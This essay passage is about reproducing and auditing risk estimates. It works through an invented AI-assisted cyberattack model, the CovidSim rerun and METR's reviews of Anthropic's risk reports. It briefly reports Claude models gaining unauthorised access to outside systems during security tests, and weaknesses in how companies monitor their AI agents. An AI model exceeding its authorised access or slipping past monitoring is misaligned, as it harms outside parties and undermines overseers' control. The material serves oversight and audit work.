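If the code confuses the mean with the median, a script will write $6 million throughout the manuscript, and the manuscript will still pass a consistency check. METR's fitting mistake would have passed too, because the published horizons matched the code's output. Bauer acknowledges this limit, writing that the code package verifies and illustrates the derivations but "is not evidence for them".

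A claim can also be wrong when the numbers behind it are correct. Pinto's first version claimed that the effect of steering had "no universal sign" across AI models, but it reported only positive ratios of the effect in agents to the effect in chat. One model's ratio of 0.43, for example, meant that steering had a weaker effect in agents than in chat, but in the same direction.

Other numbers are correct but combine results so different that the total describes none of them. In the medical study, a program that monitors for growing disparities detected 40 of 48 simulated changes and raised 27 false alarms. Roy and colleagues found that all 27 false alarms came from one of their three random seeds, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. The program was either too sensitive or not sensitive enough, depending on the simulated patients.

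The checks need testing too. Pinto planted errors to see whether each check would catch them. One check was supposed to read a figure caption in the paper but read a copy in another file. The planted error was in that copy, so the check passed its test even though the published caption lacked a note about an exclusion. Only a separate review caught the omission. A later audit found seven checks that gave the same result whatever their input. The safest test is to change a number in the final manuscript, such as 18.5 to 18.6, and see whether the build fails.

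### Stating what a reader can repeat

Pinto distinguishes three things that a reader might try to do with the release:

| Task | Possible from Pinto's release? |
|---|---|
| Recompute the published numbers from stored results | Yes, for every number |
| Regenerate the stored results | Partly, because some records are too large to release |
| Regenerate the language models' original outputs | No, because it requires running the models again |

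Most papers are less specific. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, 2026), a study of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, states that the data and code needed to reproduce the analysis are public, but readers have to open the release to find out at which step the reproduction starts.

Pinto refers readers to an appendix for the level that each artifact supports, but the appendix lists 47 study designs and gives no levels. The automated checks evidently did not cover this reference.

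Pinto also withheld the text AI models produced while steering was suppressing their refusals. The released records keep every field the calculations use, and the main table comes out the same without the text. Cyber risk modelers could treat detailed attack descriptions the same way.

Some papers describe releases that do not exist yet. The 29 May 2026 version of Roth's paper describes the raw result files as "not yet public" and a bundle that would rerun everything with one command as "in development". At that point, readers could compare the text with the file of values or rerun the experiments, but could not recompute the values from the original results. Authors sometimes keep such promises, as SaferAI did with the code for its simulated experts. But the paper's wording stays the same whether or not the release appears, so authors should state what is available at publication and describe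 plans separately.

### Digits, ranges and definitions

A simulation might output an expected loss of $18,512,406. With 100,000 draws, the Monte Carlo error is about $0.2 million, so the paper should give $18.5 million. With 10,000 draws, the error is $0.7 million, so "about $18 million" or "about $19 million" is precise enough. The stored file should keep every digit for anyone who wants to recompute the result.

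This rule only limits the digits. The assumptions usually matter far more than the random draws, as they do here:

| What varies | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Random draws (95% interval, 100,000 draws) | $18.0 million to $18.9 million |
| Correlation between the two steps, from 0 to 0.5 | $18.5 million to $21 million |
| Log standard deviation of the loss, from 1 to 2 | $10 million to $44 million |
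| Both assumptions together | $10 million to $50 million |

Publishing only the first range would make the estimate look about forty times as precise as it is. A breakdown by assumption also shows readers which one is most worth disputing. Murray and colleagues include a similar analysis of how much each risk factor contributes to the uncertainty in their cyber models.

Roy and colleagues recommend reporting what a test can detect alongside its result. Their diagnostic correctly identified the cause of a disparity in all 144 controlled cases, but when given the wrong columns of data it missed all 48 cases without warning. A risk modeller who reports no catastrophes in 10,000 simulated years should also state that an event with a 1-in-10,000 annual probability would fail to appear in more than a third of runs of that length.

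A precise probability can still mislead a reader who has a different event in mind. In the invented model, an average attack has a 6% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the year's 1,000 attacks succeeds is above 99%. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation puts their AI system in a lower risk class, and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

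### Conditions and labels

Bauer's main result depends on courts recognising a company's interest in keeping people able to take over from AI. Bauer knows of no court that has done so, and therefore presents the model as showing what would follow if one did. Most risk estimates need to state their conditions in a similar way. For example, the invented model's estimate of $18.5 million holds if criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year and success at one step does not make success at the other more likely.

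The label "illustrative" means that a number demonstrates a method and is not evidence about the world. It has to be next to the number, because people copy figures without the surrounding text. After titotal asked about the *AI 2027* curve, Lifland explained that it was only a rough sketch, but others had already used it to judge the forecast. Roy and colleagues put their main limitation in the abstract, writing that all their results come from synthetic data and do not establish clinical validity. But a label does not help much if the authors then base a recommendation on the number.

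### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a press release for the invented model begins, "AI will cost companies $18.5 million a year." The model does not support "will", because $18.5 million is an average over possible outcomes, and the model gives a four-in-five chance of a smaller loss. The figure also includes all the damage from AI-assisted attacks, even damage the same criminals would have caused without AI. In the earlier example where AI raised the first step's chance of success, AI accounted for only $1.85 million of the total.

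A claim that the artifacts do support might read:

> In an illustrative model, 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a year cause an expected loss of $10 million to $50 million, depending on two assumptions. The central estimate is $18.5 million, with a four-in-five chance that the loss is smaller.

| Part of the claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "Illustrative" | The inputs are invented |
| "1,000 AI-assisted attacks" | The parameter file |
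| "$10 million to $50 million" | Runs with other values for the correlation and the log standard deviation |
| "$18.5 million" | The mean of the stored losses |
| "Four-in-five chance" | The share of stored losses below the mean |

The sample bundle contains only the central run, so the modellers would have to add the other runs before publishing the range. If nine experts had supplied the inputs, the claim could begin "Based on the judgement of nine experts" instead.

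### Two meanings of "conservative"

Authors often call an estimate "conservative", which can mean two nearly opposite things. Roth describes some measured effects of flawed testing as "conservative lower bounds", meaning that the true effects are probably at least that large. In risk assessment, the word often means a deliberate overestimate. Gasiola and colleagues explain that an assessor can use the upper end of an uncertain probability's range to err on the side of caution, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation.

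In the invented model, an author who wanted to avoid overstating the risk could use a log standard deviation of 1 and report $10 million, while one who wanted to avoid understating it could use 2 and report $44 million. Only the second estimate would exceed a regulator's limit of $20 million. If the first author writes "a conservative estimate of $10 million", a reader who takes "conservative" to mean an overestimate will mistake a lower bound for an upper bound. Writing "at least $10 million" avoids this confusion.

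Overestimating one quantity can also lead to underestimating another. The expected loss was $18.5 million with AI and $16.6 million without it. If the modellers raised only the second figure to $18 million, to be cautious, AI's estimated contribution would fall from $1.85 million to $0.5 million.

Caution in every input adds up quickly. Suppose the modellers replace each of the three uncertain inputs with its 95th percentile, which is about 0.43 for the first step, 0.55 for the second and $1.18 million for the mean loss:

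1,000 × 0.43 × 0.55 × $1.18 million ≈ $280 million

This is 15 times the expected loss. Each input has a 5% chance of being higher, but in the model, the chance of a loss above $280 million is less than 1%. Modellers who want a figure with a 5% chance of being exceeded should use the 95th percentile of the simulated losses, about $70 million.

Using cautious values for every input also distorts comparisons between risks. Raising each input by 20% increases the result by a factor of about 1.7 (1.2³) in a model that multiplies three factors, and about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰) in one that multiplies ten. A scenario could therefore rank higher on a list of priorities just because somebody modelled it in more detail. It is better to use best estimates for the inputs and apply any margin of safety once, to the result, where readers can see it.

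### Whether qualified estimates are still useful

An official with ten minutes to read a briefing could fairly object that a range from $10 million to $50 million may seem unhelpful for making a decision, and that people who see five caveats beside every number may learn to skip the caveats.

The objection is right about caveats that don't affect the decision. Pinto's appendix lists more than 60 threats to the study's conclusions, which few readers will finish, but the limitations section of the main text lists only nine. A risk modeller can likewise keep a qualification beside the number if it could change what the reader does, and move the rest to an appendix.

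A wide range of loss estimates can often still support a decision. Suppose annual losses are estimated at $10 million to $50 million, and a security programme costing $3 million a year would halve them. The programme would save between $5 million and $25 million a year, so it is worth buying even at the low end of the range.

If the programme cost $15 million, the central estimate would be a reason to reject it, because halving an expected loss of $18.5 million would save only about $9 million. The programme would pay for itself if the expected loss were above $30 million, which, with independent steps, requires a log standard deviation above about 1.8. An official given only the $18.5 million estimate would reject the programme without knowing that the decision depended on this assumption. Reporting the range and its cause would let the official ask the modellers how confident they are that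 the log standard deviation is below about 1.8.

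## What an outside auditor can check

The people who chose a log standard deviation of 1.5 can say how confident they are in it, but they also have the most reason to defend it. An outside auditor has no stake in the number, but what they can establish depends largely on what the organisation lets them see.

### Four levels of access

An auditor of a risk estimate may have only the published text, or the text and public code. With an agreement, they may also see private data or even work inside the organisation. These levels of access compare as follows for the invented attack-chain model.

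| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the printed inputs give the printed result | The cause of any difference |
| Public code | Whether the code does what the text describes, and how far each input moves the result | Whether Beta(2,8) matches what the experts answered |
| Private data under agreement | Whether the inputs follow from the expert answers and incident records | Records that the organisation did not hand over |
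| Presence inside the organisation | Which versions the modellers tried and dropped, and who objected | Whether attackers behave as the model assumes |

An auditor can learn a lot from the text alone if the modellers print every input. For example, an auditor who redoes the multiplication would notice the effect of the undisclosed $1 million cap, but would need the code to find the line that causes it. If the modellers had discarded the two highest expert answers before fitting Beta(2,8), only the private data would show it. If they had tried twenty seeds and published the most convenient one, there might be no record of it, and the auditor would have to hear about it from someone who was there.

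One weakness of private data is that the organisation being audited selects it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An auditor who received only the original 141,000 transcripts could not have noticed the gap, though in this case preparing material for an outside reader helped to expose it.

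An auditor's access also does not extend to anyone else. Readers can rerun the *AI 2027* program without permission, but not anything that an evaluator saw under a confidentiality agreement.

### Checking the code and checking the model

Every check in the table except the last tests whether the modellers did what they say they did, which engineers call verification. Validation tests whether the model resembles the world, and an auditor can approach it through past data, stress tests and rival models.

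To check the model against past data, an auditor needs a recorded count of something it predicts. The invented model gives a 90% chance that between about 8 and 155 attacks succeed in a year. If insurers' records showed 400, the inputs would almost certainly be wrong. If they showed 30, the model would pass, but it would also pass with almost any other count in that range. Incomplete reporting weakens the test further. If 180 attacks succeed but only a third of the victims report them, the records will show 60, which matches the model's average even though the true number is three times as high.

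Jackson and colleagues expect such tests to get harder. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work without anyone recording it, fewer attacks will be known to have happened without AI. The baseline for measuring AI's contribution would then have to come from experiments with recruited participants.

A stress test pushes an input well beyond its usual range. With 10,000 attacks a year instead of 1,000, the invented model gives $185 million, because it multiplies its inputs. The code is working correctly, but the auditor can ask whether criminals could find 10,000 targets as easy to attack as the first 1,000, and whether companies attacked ten times as often would leave their defences unchanged. Dependence between inputs is also worth stress-testing, though there can be many pairs to test. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten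 parameters have forty-five.

An auditor might also build a rival model from different evidence. For example, they could take insurers' total payments for this class of company, say $200 million a year, and multiply by the share of attacks that used AI, say 20%. That gives $40 million a year, about twice the original estimate. The gap would show that at least one model is missing something, but not which one. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing models with different structures is difficult.

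### CovidSim and the independent rerun

The best precedent comes from epidemiology. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, a study that used a simulation later named CovidSim. Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither country took measures against the new coronavirus. The study influenced Britain's decision to lock down a week later, but the simulation's code was not public. Ferguson described it as thousands of lines of undocumented C code that he had written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza.

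A version of the program came out in late April, after software engineers had helped tidy it. Programmers soon complained that it was poorly structured, lacked tests and, above all, could give different results from the same seeds. A team at the University of Edinburgh reported one case in which the output depended on whether the program built a data table afresh or loaded a saved copy. A pseudonymous critic emphasized a difference of around 80,000 deaths after 80 days. Defenders replied that the model was random by design and that the researchers averaged many runs.

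The defence was reasonable about the headline result, because a large gap between runs on day 80 need not mean a large gap in the final figure. In an epidemic that doubles every five days, a run that takes off five days late has half as many deaths on a given day of the growth phase, yet it can finish with nearly the same total. The defence was not reasonable about the bug, because if the same seed gives two answers for no known reason, nobody can tell harmless variation from a mistake.

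Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the analysis under CODECHECK, a scheme he co-founded in which an independent person runs a paper's code and publishes a certificate of the outcome. In his certificate, from the end of May 2020, Eglen reported that he had reproduced the main results of Report 9, with most differences under 5%.

This settled whether the published tables could have come from the model, which some critics had doubted. A CODECHECK reviewer runs the authors' workflow and records the output without judging the science, so the check could not show whether the model was right. It also did not show whether the code was well written.

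Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects at the start of an epidemic) of about 3.5. Report 9 had used 2.4, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6. Edeling and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, varied the inputs systematically. They found that 19 of the 940 parameters mattered most, and that the model magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300%. They also found that its predictions fitted the observed data poorly, and concluded that uncertainty about the inputs was only part of the problem.

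The program could reproduce its own tables to within about 5%, and the May 2020 argument about random seeds was mostly about that discrepancy. A larger error was in the program's most important input, which was probably too low by a third.

### Risk reports that nobody can run

An auditor could rerun CovidSim's program, but most of what AI companies publish about catastrophic risk is prose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. The report supports each claim with tests, experience with earlier models and reasoning about how training works.

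An auditor can examine each step of such an argument but cannot rerun it to reproduce the conclusion. The wording also allows very different estimates. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of severe misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance that the safeguards contain it, while another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The chance of severe misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is then 0.25% for the first reader (1% × 25%) and 5% for the second (10% × 50%), a twentyfold difference even if both agree with every sentence.

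In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should spend less effort auditing those claims and more effort producing concrete evidence, as scientists do.

Part of a risk argument can be written as rules that an auditor can run, without estimating a probability. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), an assessor inspects a project's files and scores its security controls from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a rating of how feasible each known type of attack is. Anyone with the same scores and the same version of the rules gets the same ratings. Huang and colleagues also proved that strengthening a control never raises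 an attack's feasibility rating, a property that the invented model's auditor could only test case by case. When they raised a set of controls to the top score in one project, its total rating fell from 324 to 266. The proof covers only the rules. A person still assigns the scores and decides which controls count against which attacks, and the framework deliberately does not estimate how often attacks happen.

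### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, usually with access to non-public versions. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research. A survey of how staff used the company's model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. An auditor needs a fixed version of a document as much as of code, but the text was changing during this review. METR therefore wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), of the report with the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

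Three later reviews show how differently redactions can affect what the public learns.

| Published | Subject | METR's conclusion | What Anthropic withheld from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Risk probably low | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated-research section of the same report | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed | METR describes any redaction that mattered |
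| 5 November 2026 | How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating | About twice the earlier pace | Most of the most informative evidence |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

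Anthropic redacted some examples from the public risk report, and those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who saw only the public text would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

The section on automated research had a similar gap. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI of less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence is defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would hardly guess how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks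 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much more to work with for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

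The public can inspect only some of the evidence for this claim. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gives an estimate of 1.4.

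From those figures alone, a reader could not tell a large acceleration from a small one. METR's team also weighed intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which Anthropic redacted. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But for them, the "twice as fast" figure is much like an expert panel's answer without the written reasons. It may be well founded, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but outsiders cannot recompute it.

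### Who controls the audit

Anthropic changed METR's terms on 15 October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review because it had been arranged under the old terms.

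Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend three weeks on an exercise inside the company. They found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this. The evaluators would have to return to check the repairs themselves.

Being present doesn't let the auditor set the agenda either. During the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

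### What rules and standards ask for

Legal requirements for AI risk models are still loose. Measure 3.3 of the European Union's code of practice calls on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on them. The code also calls for independent external evaluation in many cases, but of the AI system rather than the risk model. A developer could commission good tests and still combine the results in a faulty risk model that no outsider had examined.

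California's SB 53 defines the harm more exactly, describing a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish their assessments but, like the European code, mostly leaves the method to modellers.

Banks have faced more detailed expectations for years. The Federal Reserve's 2026 letter on model risk is SR 26-2, but an earlier letter, SR 11-7 of 2011, set out the approach that became standard. It divided validation into three parts: assessing whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring whether it still works as conditions change, and comparing its output with actual results. It also called for "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the incentive to find faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get them fixed. Rerunning the code would meet very little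 of this.

The White House has so far focused on getting auditors access to AI companies. Companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic cited this pledge when it announced METR's new access.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model specified scenarios and the dependence between their steps. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits on tolerable risk before certifying a system for use. Audit findings, which mostly have no consequences at present, would then affect certification. Every modelling choice would also matter more, since a developer whose estimate was just over the limit would have a strong motive to find a distribution with a thinner tail.

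### Assumptions that expire and evidence in tiers

Jackson and colleagues treat validation, assumption tracking and institutional design as connected problems. They want to combine risk modelling with independent evaluation, "transparent and tiered disclosure", and institutions that can keep models up to date. An unchanged model of AI risk can become wrong because the systems it describes improve every few months.

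A register of assumptions would help an auditor to notice. For the invented model, it might begin like this:

| Assumption | What would show that it is out of date | Effect on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year | A new count from incident records | Proportional: 2,000 attacks give $37 million |
| Success at one step says nothing about the other | Tests in which the same AI system attempts both | $21 million at a correlation of 0.5 |
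| The average loss does not depend on the number of attacks | Insurers' payments per claim in a bad year | Unknown until someone models it |

Modellers tend to leave out assumptions like the one in the third row, because no parameter represents them. The *AI 2027* forecasters had assumed without noticing that software improvements never get harder to find, and modellers cannot list an assumption in a register if nobody has spotted it. An outsider can still use the register to see which assumptions the modellers were aware of, which makes the missing ones easier to look for.

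Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail. For example, the public could see the equations, code, ranges and results. Vetted reviewers could also see the attack steps and individual expert answers, with names removed, and a government body could see everything. In the public release of the invented model, the two steps might appear only as A and B. Anyone could still recompute the $18.5 million, because the multiplication doesn't depend on what the steps are. But readers of the public release couldn't judge whether 0.2 is a sensible probability for "step A", so the vetted reviewers would have to publish their judgement, with as much of their reasoning as possible.

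### Objections to opening the books

A good attack-chain model identifies the step that holds attackers back, which an attacker would want to know. This is a sound reason to withhold some descriptions from the public, but not from a reviewer with a security clearance. It seldom applies to the seed, the parameter file's format or the script that computes the average.

**Trade secrets** are harder to deal with. Anthropic justified its November redactions by saying that the information could help other developers go faster, which, if true, is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worthwhile despite them, and suggests that Congress subpoena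 the redacted material. Cotra thinks secrecy also has a drawback within the industry, because competitors rarely share details in private, for legal and social reasons, and so learn about each other's safety methods mainly through publication.

A less drastic remedy would be to give a second evaluator the same files and have them do the analysis separately. The first evaluator could also publish a hash of every file it relied on, adding a long random string to each file before hashing so that nobody could work out a short file's contents by guessing. If the company released the files years later, readers could confirm that they were the ones the evaluator had seen.

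The expense of an audit rises steeply with the level of access it needs. Tracing a thirty-line model by hand takes an afternoon, and automated tools can now find many of the mismatches between text and code. A second expert panel like SaferAI's would cost around $10,000. METR's acceleration study took roughly half a person-year. Few organisations could pay for such a study each time a model changes, and few people are qualified to do one. It makes sense to reserve investigations that need inside access for estimates on which a company or government is about to act.

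In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its office is in a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at will. These complaints about ties, size and access closely match the incentive, competence and influence that American bank supervisors asked for in 2011.

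METR's record shows some independence from Anthropic. It took no payment from the company for the acceleration study, apart from free use of its AI models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It has also published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and good character does not remove that pressure. A bank examiner can criticise a bank without risking access to it, because the law guarantees that access.

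If evaluators published more evidence, outsiders would have to rely less on their character. Cotra argues that this lets other scientists judge which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. She admits that METR itself doesn't publish enough. When it investigated the Hugging Face incident, METR published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code, so outsiders can assess its reasoning but can't rerun its analysis.

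An audit can give false assurance. *Nature*'s headline about the CovidSim rerun gave the simulation a "thumbs up", though Eglen had checked only that the results could be reproduced. People can just as easily repeat "METR agrees that risk is low" without mentioning the doubts about whether anyone would have detected a higher risk.

Passing a check is stronger evidence that an estimate is sound if the check was likely to catch a bad one. Suppose one in five published risk estimates is far too low, and auditors never reject a sound one. If rerunning the code exposes only 5% of the bad estimates, a pass lowers the chance that an estimate is bad from 20% to 19%. If a deeper audit of the inputs and assumptions exposes half of them, a pass lowers it to 11%. Nobody has measured these detection rates for AI risk models. An auditor could estimate them much as Pinto tested automated checks, by planting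 errors in a copy of a model and counting how many a colleague finds.
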